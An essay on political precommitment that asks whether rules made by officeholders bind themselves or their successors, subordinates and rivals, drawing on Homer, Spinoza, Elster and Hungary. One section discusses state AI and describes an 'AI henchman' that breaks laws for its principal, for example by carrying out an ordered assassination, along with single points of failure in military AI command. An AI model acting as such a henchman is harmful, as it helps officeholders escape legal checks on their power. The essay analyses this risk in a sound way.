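# Binding oneself versus binding successors, subordinates and rivals

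## Rules that limit their makers and rules that limit others

People who hold public power often make rules that limit public power. Legislatures cap the number of terms a president may serve, and presidents sign orders on how ministries may handle personal data. An officeholder is a person or group that currently holds public power, such as a president, a minister, a ruling party or a legislative majority. A rule that an officeholder makes to limit public power may restrict the officeholder or somebody else.

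Political theorists use "self-binding" or "precommitment" for an act by which someone makes a later choice of their own harder or impossible, in order to prevent it. Binding others means making a rule that restricts people other than its maker. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A government that passes a law strictly limiting surveillance may be giving up a power of its own, or it may be denying that power to the people it expects to replace it.

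### Ulysses and his crew

The standard example of self-binding comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). As Ulysses (Odysseus) sails home from Troy, the goddess Circe warns him that he will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She advises him to plug his crew's ears with wax so that they can row past safely. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew must tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they must add more rope.

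Ulysses tells the crew all this before they reach the island, because he thinks it wrong that only one or two of them should know what Circe foretold. He puts wax in their ears and they tie him up. The Sirens promise him knowledge of everything that happens on earth. He wants to stay and listen, and signals to the crew with his eyebrows to untie him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and pull the ropes tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and set him free.

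Ulysses's order is a case of self-binding because he gives it, it restrains him, and he is the person it should benefit, since without the ropes he would go to the Sirens and die. If any of these facts changed, the case would be different. A captain who ties a drunken sailor to the mast may be doing him a kindness, but he is restraining someone else. A captain who lets pirates tie him up in exchange for his crew's freedom is not guarding against a bad choice of his own. Ulysses is guarding against one, because he trusts his judgement on Circe's island more than the judgement he will have within earshot of the song.

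The ropes alone would not have been enough, because the men who tied Ulysses up could also untie him. The plan needed a crew that would refuse its captain's direct order, though on a ship the latest order normally replaces earlier ones. Krzysztof Pelc, in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from his inaugural lecture as a professor of international relations at Oxford, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer this is fairly easy, because Ulysses had told them beforehand what he would ask for and how to respond, and they knew why. The wax also protected them from the song, and his ordinary authority returned once the danger had passed. Political cases seldom meet all these conditions.

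### Spinoza's king

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza applied the story to government in his *Political Treatise*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1677. In it he designed a monarchy that would not slide into tyranny. Citizens must obey the king's commands even when they think them absurd, but the king may decide nothing until he has heard a large council. The council draws its members from every clan of citizens, and its first duty is to defend the state's fundamental laws, which the king himself cannot repeal.

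Spinoza reconciles absolute obedience to the king with laws that stand above the king's commands by treating the fundamental laws as the king's own permanent decrees. A minister who refuses an order that violates them is therefore obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied to the mast. Spinoza adds that Ulysses threatened his men while the Sirens sang and thanked them later. Neither detail is in Homer's account, but both suit the argument, because a king can threaten his ministers and they may hope that he will thank them later.

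According to Spinoza, kings commonly do the same with their judges, telling them to do justice without special regard for anyone, including the king himself if he commands something they know to be against established law. Kings are men, Spinoza writes, and the Sirens' song catches them too. In a stable monarchy all law is the king's declared will, but "not everything that the king wills is law".

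Spinoza's ministers may refuse an order only if it is inconsistent with the fundamental laws. They must carry out every other order, even one that is foolish or that they would have decided differently.

He also expected little from a written guarantee. He thought people would do better to hand over their rights without conditions than to rely on conditions that nobody could enforce. So the army he proposes consists only of citizens, and every citizen bears arms. A king who tried to undermine the foundations of the state would arouse "the indignation of the greatest part of an armed multitude". If a minister refuses the king, many armed citizens might refuse too.

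The comparison with Ulysses is imperfect, though. Ulysses made his plan for himself, and it lapsed once the ship was clear of the island. A fundamental law may be much older than the king it constrains, and that king may have agreed to nothing except to take the throne on the terms offered. Spinoza himself says he knows of no monarch whom people elected without explicit conditions, which suggests that someone other than the king wrote them. Calling them "the king's eternal decrees" treats a whole line of kings as one person. The political theorist Jon Elster quotes the passage in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) as an early comparison of individual with political self-binding, but he explains in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* that he had by then changed his mind about how well the comparison fits constitutions.

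### Four targets

A rule that limits power can restrict its maker or the maker's successors, subordinates or rivals. This is true outside government too. Suppose a shop owner knows that she overspends in good months, so she restricts herself by asking her bank to refuse any withdrawal from the reserve account unless her sister countersigns it. She then restricts her successors by writing into the family trust that whoever runs the shop after her may not sell the building. She gives up nothing by this if she never meant to sell. She restricts her subordinates by requiring her staff to get her approval for any refund above fifty pounds, a rule that doesn't apply to her own refunds. Finally, she persuades the local traders' association to ban stalls on the pavement, which forces a rival who sells the same goods from a stall outside her door to move.

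These may all be good rules. The refund limit probably prevents some theft, and the building may be worth keeping. Binding other people isn't dishonest, and most law does it. But only the arrangement with the bank takes a choice away from the owner, so the other three rules are not evidence of her self-restraint. A single rule can also bind more than one party. If the countersignature requirement stays in force after the owner retires, it will restrict whoever takes over the account.

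### Two kinds of state AI

Spinoza asked how ministers should respond to an unlawful command. Governments now face the same question about state AI, meaning the AI systems they use, above all in the military, intelligence, policing and administration. Whoever builds or buys such a system has to decide how it will respond to an unlawful order, and there are two broad options. One is AI that obeys its controller, which carries out the instructions of whoever commands it. The other is AI that answers to institutions, which follows law and authorised procedure and refuses orders that break them, including orders from the top.

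*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and their co-authors, draws nearly the same distinction. It starts from a loyal agent, one that consistently acts for the benefit of the person instructing it (its principal) and according to that person's instructions. A "law-following AI" is loyal within the bounds of the law, while an "AI henchman" is loyal without that limit. The henchman still obeys most laws most of the time because getting caught would hurt its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It breaks the law when doing so serves the principal and is worth the risk. The two systems might therefore behave much alike on an ordinary day, and a ministry could use one for years without learning which kind it had.

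O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors put most weight on AI systems following central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). They do not want them to have to follow every regulation, and they would let a system take some legal risk. They are also more confident in the case for government than for private business.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its commercial Claude models to behave, says Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic argues that such seizures have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that Claude should think of itself as one of these "many hands". It should refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to consider more than whether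 an action is legal, partly because laws could change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely. Claude should also weigh whether someone is gaining power by a fair and open process and whether that power remains subject to checks.

Spinoza's ministers resemble AI that answers to institutions. They serve the king and carry out his orders, except those that break the law he is supposed to uphold. The ministers had to know the law, but with software somebody has to decide which laws count and how to interpret them. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, makes this one of his main cautions in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (2026), arguing that if AI refuses illegal orders, the way people put the law into operation becomes critical. He also warns that legal orders can produce intolerable outcomes. An officeholder who controlled how the law was interpreted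 could own a law-abiding system that always agreed with the officeholder.

### Software in place of people who might refuse

Rulers have always had to work through other people, who sometimes refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a Lawfare article by legal scholars, gives three reasons why an American official might resist an order from the president. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute those who comply, and officials' own moral and political commitments may lead them to delay carrying out an order that is lawful but distasteful. The article argues that there is no reason to think AI systems in the same jobs would face any of these incentives by default. It predicts that developers will optimise the systems to obey their principals, and ultimately the president, unless the law requires otherwise.

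O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, discuss a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court case on presidential immunity. A president orders Seal Team Six, a Navy special operations unit, to assassinate a political rival. Whether or not the president is immune, the members of the unit have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obey. If the unit were instead made up of AI agents trained only for loyalty, nobody could meaningfully punish them, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think they might carry out the order.

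*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes sufficient human control as one of the things that have prevented nuclear war, and raises the question of whether AI control of dangerous weapons would leave any room for human disobedience.

This argument has so far rested on incentives, and it has limits. Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, since plenty of soldiers and officials have carried out unlawful orders. It also has drawbacks, because an official who can obstruct an abuse can also obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose, and the Lawfare scholars accept that obedient AI might make government more efficient and responsive. They also wrote that AI had not yet transformed the work of the executive branch. Use is spreading, and Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has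 reached 1.5 million users. But that figure counts people who use AI in their jobs, and is weak evidence of how many jobs AI has taken over.

Still, a government does not have to replace everyone for the check to weaken. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) notes that militaries ask officers and soldiers to use independent judgement only in very narrow circumstances, and that this is enough to stop one illegal order from causing a catastrophe. As autonomous systems take over their posts, control can become concentrated at a single point at the top, which is one route to a coup. Some remedies suit commanders, such as cryptographic checks that an order is genuine, which protect their control against hackers. But Torges observes that commanders often resist requirements that a second party consent or that the system refuse illegal orders, and that a check on the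 commander typically needs the commander's agreement.

Suppose a president announces that military AI must refuse unlawful orders. If the system refuses a colonel but the president's staff can switch the refusal off, the rule binds subordinates. If it takes effect after the next election, it binds successors, and if it covers only the forces of provinces that the opposition governs, it binds rivals. It binds the president only if it applies to the president's own orders during the current term and the president cannot lift it. The same announcement could describe any of these rules, so a limit on state AI written by current officeholders may not bind them.

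## Why Elster stopped describing constitutions as self-binding

Jon Elster's first long discussion of Ulysses, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), was mainly about individuals who are weak and know it. A perfectly rational sailor would hear the Sirens, judge that the song was not worth dying for, and sail on. Ulysses could not trust himself to do that, but he could arrange beforehand to get the same result. Elster called this imperfect rationality and thought that philosophers and social scientists had almost entirely ignored it. In a short passage, he suggested that a whole society might do something similar through its political institutions. By 2000 he had withdrawn the suggestion, and his reasons apply to any rule that officeholders offer as proof of their own restraint.

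### What counts as binding oneself

Elster gave five criteria for self-binding instead of a single definition. Rothwell (2025) discusses them in detail in *Ulysses Rebound*, a philosophy dissertation on constitutional precommitment.

1. A person makes one decision now in order to raise the probability of making a certain other decision later. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes so that he won't smoke next week meets this criterion. A smoker who leaves her packet at home by accident does not, even if she smokes just as little.
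2. The early decision must not leave the person with all the old options, or with those and more. Someone who saves for a year gives up spending now, but at the end he can do everything he could have done before and can afford other things too. A patient who asks the pharmacist to hand over only a few tablets at a time really has lost an option.
3. The decision must set off some causal process in the outside world. This excludes what Elster calls "decisions to decide". A man who has broken three resolutions to stop drinking has good reason to expect that he will break a fourth, so he needs something other than his own resolve to rely on.
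4. The early decision must meet less inner resistance than the later one would have met without it. If a smoker plans to build up her willpower at the gym, and going to the gym takes as much willpower as giving up cigarettes, she has gained nothing.
5. Binding oneself must be something a person does, as opposed to something he fails to do. Elster's illustration is upbringing. A grown child may approve of how her parents raised her, but almost any upbringing can teach a child to approve of it. That she is content to stay as she is does not show that she would have chosen it.

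Ulysses's order to be tied to the mast meets all five conditions. It relies on ropes and his crew to restrain him, it is easy to give before he hears the Sirens, and nobody would have tied him up if he had said nothing.

Rothwell reads the second criterion strictly, as requiring that the unwanted act no longer be available to the person. Elster's own list of self-binding techniques is looser. It includes the smoker who sets off on a long mountain walk without cigarettes and so cannot smoke, but also the smoker who tells his friends he has given up and will face sarcastic comments if he smokes. Elster thought the second technique, which changes the consequences of an act, was generally more useful.

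Elster extended the idea of self-binding to politics to answer an old complaint about direct democracy. If citizens vote on everything, or can dismiss their representatives at any time, policy will swing with opinion. Elster called such a system "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient", terms that also describe a weak-willed person. He suggested that regular elections might be "the electorate's method of binding itself", since voters must live with the government they chose until the next election. He put independent central banks in the same class. He also took up Lindbeck's proposal to hold elections at random intervals. Politicians who know the date can pass unpopular measures early and save popular ones for the end, but they could not plan this if the vote might come at any time. Elster thought random elections might let the electorate bind both itself and the politicians.

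Even then, Elster noted that the comparison with Ulysses was only partly valid and that it was debatable whether a society could bind "itself" at all. He also concluded that no generation has a duty to feel bound by its predecessors or a right to bind its successors.

### Seip's remark and the argument behind it

The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, Elster's friend and mentor, objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster calls this "too stark", but he now thinks it closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that even Ulysses bound others as well as himself, since he had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

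He had been moving this way for some years. In *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, Elster (1994) quotes Seip and calls collective self-binding a "fiction or myth", though he goes on using the idea. He gives his reasons most fully in *Compromisos previos y constitucionalismo*, the Spanish translation of an essay he describes as partly self-criticism.

Elster thinks he confused what a rule does with why people made it. *Ulysses and the Sirens* argued largely against functional explanation, which accounts for an institution by its benefits, yet his remark about elections was a functional explanation. Fixed terms may well protect voters from their own impulses, but that is no evidence that voters adopted them for protection, and Elster now says that obviously no electorate ever did. When voters lose the power to recall their representatives at will, he thinks the explanation must have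 more to do with the motives of politicians, who get to keep their seats.

Delays are a good example of how much a rule's effect can differ from its purpose. In Norway, one parliament has to propose a constitutional amendment and another has to adopt it. A delay like this would help people who discount the future hyperbolically. Such people value a reward of size W, due in t days, at W/(1 + kt), where k measures their impatience. Suppose k = 1 and a man can have £50 on Friday or £100 the following Monday. On the Sunday before, the two sums are worth about 8 and 11 to him, so he intends to wait. On Friday the £50 is worth 50 and the £100, still three days off, is worth 100/4, or 25, so he takes the £50. If he had to give five days' notice of his choice, he would keep to his plan. With the more orthodox formula, in which value shrinks by the same fraction every day, he would never change his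 mind.

Elster thinks that legislators who always mean to balance the budget in some future year could conceivably suffer from a kind of procrastination. Yet he knows of nobody who has given this as a reason for a constitutional delay, and the economist R. H. Strotz identified the mechanism only in 1955. The people who wrote delays into constitutions wanted to give passions time to cool, so if the delays also cure procrastination, they do so by accident.

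A rule's useful effect doesn't show who wanted it or whom they wanted it for. Elster often finds that the people who made constitutions were restricting another group, and his clearest example is French. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment from Flanders to march on Paris. These moves set off the storming of the Bastille on 14 July and the upheaval of 5 and 6 October. The assembly prevailed, and in response to these events its constitution of 3 September 1791 barred the king from moving or stationing troops within 30,000 *toises* (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature unless the legislature requested or permitted it.

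The king took no part in writing this rule. Elster notes that the constitution gave him a veto, but he could not veto the constitution itself. The rule limited public power, but the people who wrote it lost none. They could also lift the restriction, since the legislature could invite the troops in whenever it liked.

It is harder to see who is restricting whom when the makers act as a single body. Elster imagines an assembly that writes property rights into a constitution by simple majority and lets later legislatures change them only by a two-thirds majority. Lawyers call making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary one entrenchment. The 51 per cent who voted for the rule have restricted the 49 per cent who voted against it, although the community may appear to be binding itself. If only some people have the vote, the framers may also be guarding against the poorer voters who will get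 it later. Even under universal suffrage, a majority that expects to shrink can use its 51 per cent today to require 67 per cent for repeal, which its supporters can then block with just over a third of the votes. Elster gives the real example of the American constitution's ban on paper money issued by the states, which he describes as a minority elite protecting itself against the majority.

Even if a whole people sincerely agreed to restrain itself, it would still need somebody to enforce the agreement. An heir who is afraid of squandering his money can buy a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, because the issuer is a separate party who will refuse him if he asks early. Elster says that nothing is external to society except international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and by 2000 he thought that even these could deter a country from breaking its word but not prevent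 it. Society also has "neither an ego nor an id", as he writes in *Ulysses Unbound*. One part of a person can plan ahead and restrain the others, but no group of citizens has a natural claim to speak for the general interest.

His Polish examples show a legislature that controlled its own restraints. After communism, Poland's constitution still let parliament override the constitutional court, and an ordinary law set the required majority at two-thirds. But a simple majority could change that law, so Elster calls the two-thirds requirement essentially fictitious. The lower house, the Sejm, could likewise change its own rules of procedure. From July 1992, a Senate amendment to a bill stood unless two-thirds of deputies voted against it. On 16 October the deputies reversed this rule for constitutional bills, so that a Senate amendment failed unless two-thirds voted for it. They then rejected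 the Senate's amendments to the new interim constitution.

Elster's other reason for doubt is that constitutions generally make change difficult rather than impossible. Bulgaria's requires three-quarters of all members in three votes on three different days, or two-thirds if they vote again after at least two months. Germany's bars any amendment of basic rights, but people can always act outside a constitution, and tighter restraints can make them more likely to. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee that drafted the French constitution of 1848 and thought that making change easy was less dangerous. Tocqueville compared his countrymen to lunatics who should not be tied up, in case the restraint makes them furious.

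This is the weakest part of the argument. By Elster's 1979 criteria, self-binding only has to make the later choice more probable, and a two-thirds rule can do that. He never held individuals to a higher standard. In the self-critical essay he retells a case from the economist Thomas Schelling about a cocaine clinic in Denver, where patients could write a letter incriminating themselves and leave it with the staff, who would post it if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his to the state board that licensed him. The doctor could still take cocaine, but Elster counts this as precommitment. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, he still includes making an option more costly, or available only after a delay, among the ways people bind themselves. Rothwell makes much the same criticism, and thinks Elster stopped describing constitutions as self-binding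 because he had come to take Ulysses's ropes too literally.

The French ban and the property clause would be cases of binding others even if nobody could ever amend them. Rothwell also replies that people can have commitments they never chose, so a constitution can commit citizens who had no part in making it. That may be right about commitment in general, but whether an officeholder has given anything up depends largely on who chose the rule and whose options it removed.

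### What Elster kept

Elster agreed with Seip only in part. He now separates why people adopted a rule from whether it has a useful restraining effect, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. He accepts that this effect can explain why people keep a rule, even when it doesn't explain why others made it. His example is upper houses, whose defenders have changed their justifications over time.

The speeches Elster quotes from the American constitutional convention of 1787 show that motives could be mixed from the start. James Madison wanted a Senate that would work with more coolness, system and wisdom than the popular branch, which might benefit anyone. Gouverneur Morris was binding others, since he wanted an upper house to check the popular branch's liking for paper money, which several states had used to relieve debtors. A later generation that has forgotten the quarrel over paper money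 could still keep the Senate because it slows down everybody's rash ideas, including that generation's own.

On this view, people can come to be bound by a limit that they inherited and are glad to have. Elster's own fifth criterion poses a difficulty. Citizens who grow up under a constitution and approve of it are like a grown child who approves of her upbringing, and their failure to repeal it is weak evidence that they would have adopted it. A vote to keep the rule would be better evidence, if they had a real chance to drop it when it was in their way.

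Elster thinks some framers did set out to bind themselves, and his leading case is Hungary. In 1989–90 its constitution-makers created a constitutional court that could strike down acts of parliament, and they gave parliament no power to override it. Elster calls the creation of this court an explicit act of self-binding. He contrasts it with Romania, whose 1991 constitution let parliament overrule the court by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and he suspects that self-serving legislators had something to do with it. Poland's override clause was left over from the communist constitution and survived a revision in 1992. Elster was tempted to believe that parliament could not bring itself to give up the power.

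### The Hungarian court after 2010

Arato and Miklósi trace the Hungarian constitution to two agreements among elites, in 1989 and 1990, and find that the process generated little democratic legitimacy. According to Eurozine's *The decline of liberal democracy in Europe's midst*, opposition groups and representatives of the ruling communist party outlined the plans at the National Roundtable Talks of 1989, and a parliament that the article calls illegitimate then ratified the text. The members of that parliament gave up very little, because the court would mostly restrain the freely elected parliament that replaced them. The parties at the round table gave up more, since each hoped to sit in the new parliament, but each could also count on the court to restrain the others if it lost. So "self-binding" describes the Hungarian case better than the French one, but the parties' agreement looks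 more like a mutual limit, which each side accepts for itself so that it also applies to the other.

The court became very powerful, and for about twenty years it was the main interpreter of the constitution. Then in 2010 the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution without anyone else's votes. On 18 April 2011 parliament passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. Eurozine's *Towards an illiberal democracy* reports that it undermined the independence of the constitutional court, the national bank and the media regulators. *The undignified part of constitutional analysis*, a review article that otherwise criticizes the government's critics, agrees that Fidesz refused to take in the opposition's views, entrenched its own political preferences and restricted the court's jurisdiction over budgetary matters. Parliament also enlarged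 the court from eleven judges to fifteen, which gave the new majority seats to fill. Halmai (2018), in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, concludes that the changes significantly weakened the safeguards of 1989–90, though he does not think they brought back the single-party state or the police state.

None of this proves that Elster misread the intentions of 1989, since people can sincerely bind themselves with a limit that later fails. But it is evidence against any claim that the limit would keep working, and it supports his earlier point that societies have nobody outside them to enforce their promises. A court that two-thirds of a single chamber can remake will restrain every government with fewer seats than that, but it is likely to fail against the most powerful government, which is the one citizens would most want it to restrain.

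In 1994 Elster worried mainly about courts and central banks that "may run amok", and he listed constitutional amendment as the most general remedy against a court that goes wrong. But he also saw that a parliament might abuse this remedy by amending the constitution every time it lost a case. India's parliament had long done so, and Austria's once wrote a law on Vienna's taxis into the constitution after the constitutional court had struck it down. In Hungary the majority went further and replaced the constitution that had created its constitutional court.

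### Waldron's objection and Holmes's defence

Elster's objections are largely about who wrote the rules and who can enforce them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a separate objection that would hold even if every citizen had voted for the constitution and nobody could evade it. Kis sets it out carefully in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* before arguing against it.

Ulysses can say which of his two decisions is really his, because he made one of them before the Sirens' song began. Waldron argues that citizens, by contrast, disagree about rights in good faith and while calm. Suppose that most people in one generation think free speech covers election spending, and most people in the next think it does not. There is no reason to treat the earlier majority's view as the community's real view and the later one as a lapse. Waldron accepts that communities sometimes panic, but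 a compulsory delay would deal with a panic and leave the final decision with the majority.

He adds that the crew carried out a precise instruction, while a judge has to decide what an abstract principle means in a case that its authors may never have thought of. Waldron has the same doubt about a man who gives his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking, because the arrangement depends on what the friend decides. The friend might have to decide what to do if the man's child falls ill during the party and nobody else is fit to drive. Rothwell replies that losing control of the decision was the point of handing over the keys. That seems right about the man, who chose his friend and can explain what he wants. It is less convincing about citizens, who did not choose the judges and may not agree on what they want the judges to do.

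The usual defence of constitutional limits against objections of this kind comes from Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which Waldron was answering. Holmes denies that constitutional rules simply take choices away from a people who could otherwise have made them. He compares them to the rules of grammar, which make it possible to say things. A crowd can't decide anything together until it has settled how to decide, and if the procedure is open to challenge at every meeting, it will never get to the decisions themselves. Founders who make the procedure hard to change are therefore giving later generations the means to govern themselves.

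Waldron answers that agreeing to settle questions by majority vote is different from precommitment, because it fixes how people will reach a result without ruling out any particular one, whereas Ulysses wanted to prevent a particular act. Kis thinks Waldron draws this line too sharply, because some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions. People who choose the better procedure are partly trying to stop themselves from acting on the bad decisions that the worse one would have let through, and they can have this reason even if, unlike Ulysses, they don't expect to go mad.

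Kis also argues that Waldron's objections to constitutional courts apply to elected legislatures. Members of parliament are a tiny fraction of the citizens, often disagree with the majority, and use their own judgement instead of following instructions. If these facts disqualify a court, they should disqualify a legislature as well. Rousseau accepted that conclusion and held that a people who let representatives make their laws had put themselves into servitude, but Waldron does not accept it and wants legislatures to have the last word.

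This is a good reply to Waldron, but it rests on an assumption that limits its use for judging actual rulers. Kis supposes that citizens and officials are public-spirited, because he wants to show that even people with ideal motives would have reason to bind themselves. Officeholders who write rules about their own power may have other motives. Holmes's argument has the same limitation, since a rule can make self-government possible and still be one side's restriction on the other. The ban on troops helped the French assembly to govern, since it could hardly have deliberated freely with the king's regiments camped outside, but the king had no say in the ban.

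## How to tell whom a rule binds and what its maker gains

Elster's change of mind turned largely on motives, which are hard to establish for rules that officeholders are writing now. The text of a rule is easier to examine, and together with a few facts about its maker it usually shows whose options the rule removes. It helps to ask four questions:

1. Does the rule cover its maker?
2. Does it start while the maker is in office?
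3. Who has the power to release, meaning the power to waive, amend or reinterpret the rule or to stop enforcing it?
4. Does it forbid something the maker would otherwise want to do?

The maker of a rule gives something up if the rule covers them from the start, someone else has the power to release them from it, and they want what it forbids. If any one of these conditions fails, the whole burden may fall on other people.

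### An invented rule on facial recognition

Imagine an interior minister whose party holds 55 per cent of the seats in parliament. The national police answer to the minister, and the city forces answer to mayors, most of whom belong to the opposition. Police cameras can match faces in a crowd against a database. Last year the minister had the national police use them to identify people at protests against the government, and more protests are likely before the next election, which is three years away. At the minister's request, parliament passes this rule:

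> From next month, no police force may use facial recognition at a public gathering, on anyone's orders, unless a judge has approved it for that occasion. Only a two-thirds vote of parliament may amend or suspend this rule.

The rule covers the minister's own orders and starts at once. The governing party cannot lift it without opposition votes, and it forbids something the minister did last year. The rule is self-binding if the minister proposed it to stop the ministry from scanning the next protest.

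Changing a single clause can change whom the rule binds. If it says "no city police force" instead of "no police force", the national police can still scan crowds for the minister and only the mayors have to go to a judge, so the rule binds the minister's rivals.

Suppose instead that the rule starts on the first day of the next parliament. The minister can scan crowds for three more years. After that, the rule binds the minister's successors, and it binds the minister only if the governing party wins the election.

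Next, suppose that either a judge or the minister can approve the cameras. Police chiefs still need permission, but the minister can approve any operation the ministry wants. The rule now binds the minister's subordinates, but not the minister or the next minister, who will inherit the same power.

The last variant replaces "a public gathering" with "a religious service". The minister's voters are mostly devout, and the ministry has never wanted to scan their services. The rule covers the minister, starts next month and is hard to lift, but the minister gives up nothing. The party that may win the next election suspects some congregations of extremism and might well want the cameras there, so this rule too mainly binds successors.

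### Harder cases

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 57* (1788), which historians generally attribute to him, that the House of Representatives would be slow to oppress people because every law it made would have to apply fully to its members and their friends. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule explains how this might work in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001). Lawmakers who have to write in general terms run some risk, however small, that a law will catch them or their allies, and this risk makes them more moderate.

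General wording does not guarantee this, though. One of Vermeule's hypothetical statutes punishes past theft with death. It names nobody, but legislators who know that they and their allies have never stolen know it can hurt only outsiders. Similarly, a limit on facial recognition by "forces with fewer than 20,000 officers" could exempt the national police without naming them.

A delayed start can also be ambiguous. Vermeule treats delay as a way of making lawmakers impartial, since they find it hard to predict how a law will affect them years from now. His example is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the American constitution, which delays any change in Congress's pay until after the next election of representatives, so members cannot raise their own pay for the current term. Delaying a limit on power, by contrast, spares its makers a burden during the current term. The delay may still be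 even-handed if nobody can guess who will win the election. If the minister's party is far behind in the polls, the delay makes the limit a rule for the opposition.

A rule may fail to bind its maker if the maker can repeal it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Civill Lawes*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), denied that a sovereign could be subject to his own laws. He argued that a sovereign who can repeal a law whenever he likes is already free of it, because "he that can bind, can release". The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which the US Congress passed to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts, seems to support his argument. Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca's *Institutional commitments and democracy* (1997) explains why the act was not credible. The act exempted some crucial programmes, and Congress could change the schedule of cuts, as it did in 1987.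 Above all, Congress could repeal the act just as it had passed it, and did so in 1990. The deficit for 1991 was $265 billion.

Hobbes's conclusion is too strong for most governments because his sovereign holds all the power to make law, which a minister who needs parliament's votes lacks. Even a legislature that can repeal its own law has to do so in public, which may do it political harm. But Hobbes saw that a ruler could also escape a law through its interpretation. Every law needs interpreting, so he insisted that the sovereign appoint the interpreters, because otherwise a crafty one could make himself the legislator. A minister who chose the judges who interpret the invented rule might never need to amend it.

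Current proposals on facial recognition differ in whom they bind. In the United States, Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026) describes a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems, which identify people by physical features such as the face, so an agency could not authorise its own. In Britain, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces a law under which police use must be proportionate and based on intelligence, with a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The government will write the detailed code of practice in consultation with the watchdog. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan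 but asks which safeguards will be in the act of parliament and which in the code. The answer affects how far the law binds ministers as well as the police, since ministers can usually change a code more easily than an act.

When a court or watchdog holds the power to release, it also matters who can remake that body. Daryl Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* makes this point about constitutions, arguing that citing institutions to explain why rulers keep their commitments "just pushes the puzzle back", because the institutions can be revised too. The Hungarian constitutional court is an example. If an ordinary majority could replace the judges who approve facial recognition, the two-thirds requirement in the invented rule would protect very little.

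A maker can go to great trouble to entrench a rule without giving anything up. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines two governments that each write a ban into the constitution, which makes it hard to change. One bans shops from opening on Sundays, for religious reasons. This restricts only other people, and he calls it a "sheer exercise of authority". The other government bans subsidies to public enterprises because nobody believed its threats to let loss-making firms fail. It has stopped itself from rescuing them.

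But what a maker wants can change. Sánchez-Cuenca also discusses Hernán Cortés, who sank his boats in Mexico so that his men would know there was no retreat. Cortés himself wanted to stay and fight, but he would have been safer with a way out in case the campaign went badly. Likewise, a minister with no wish to scan religious services today might want to after a terrorist attack. The question of what the maker wants should therefore cover the whole life of the rule. A ministry's past practice and budget requests are probably better evidence than what it says it wants.

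It is sometimes fairly clear that a rule binds its own makers. The French assembly that restricted the king's troops in 1791 also adopted a "self-denying ordinance", suggested by Robespierre, that made its own members ineligible for the first legislature under the new constitution. As Vermeule explains, the worry was that members who expected to sit in that legislature would give it too much power. Many of them could have hoped for seats, and they gave up that chance by voting for the ordinance.

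### A simple model of the choice

These questions help show whether a rule burdens its maker, but not why a maker would accept the burden. The following simplified model was built for this comparison and is not drawn from the literature.

An officeholder is choosing a rule for the period after the next election. A general rule will restrict whoever is in office then. An exempting rule will restrict an opponent but not the maker. Five quantities matter:

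- *p* is the maker's chance of holding office later.
- *c* is the cost to the maker of obeying the rule while in office.
- *L* is the loss the maker avoids when the rule restrains an opponent in office.
- *g* is the gain from being trusted, for example by lenders, allies or voters who deal more readily with a government that has limited itself.
- *d* is the chance that the rule survives once an opponent takes office.

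Take the general rule first. The maker gains *g* whatever happens. With probability *p* the maker is in office and pays *c*, which is an expected cost of *pc*. With probability 1 − *p* an opponent is in office, and the rule then survives with probability *d* and saves the maker *L*. Compared with having no rule, the general rule is worth

*g* − *pc* + (1 − *p*)*dL*.

The exempting rule never costs the maker *c*, and it earns no trust, on the assumption that nobody trusts officeholders more for restricting their opponents. It is worth

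(1 − *p*)*dL*.

If *d* is the same for both rules, the general rule is worth *g* − *pc* more to the maker than the exempting one, so the maker will choose it only if *g* is greater than *pc*.

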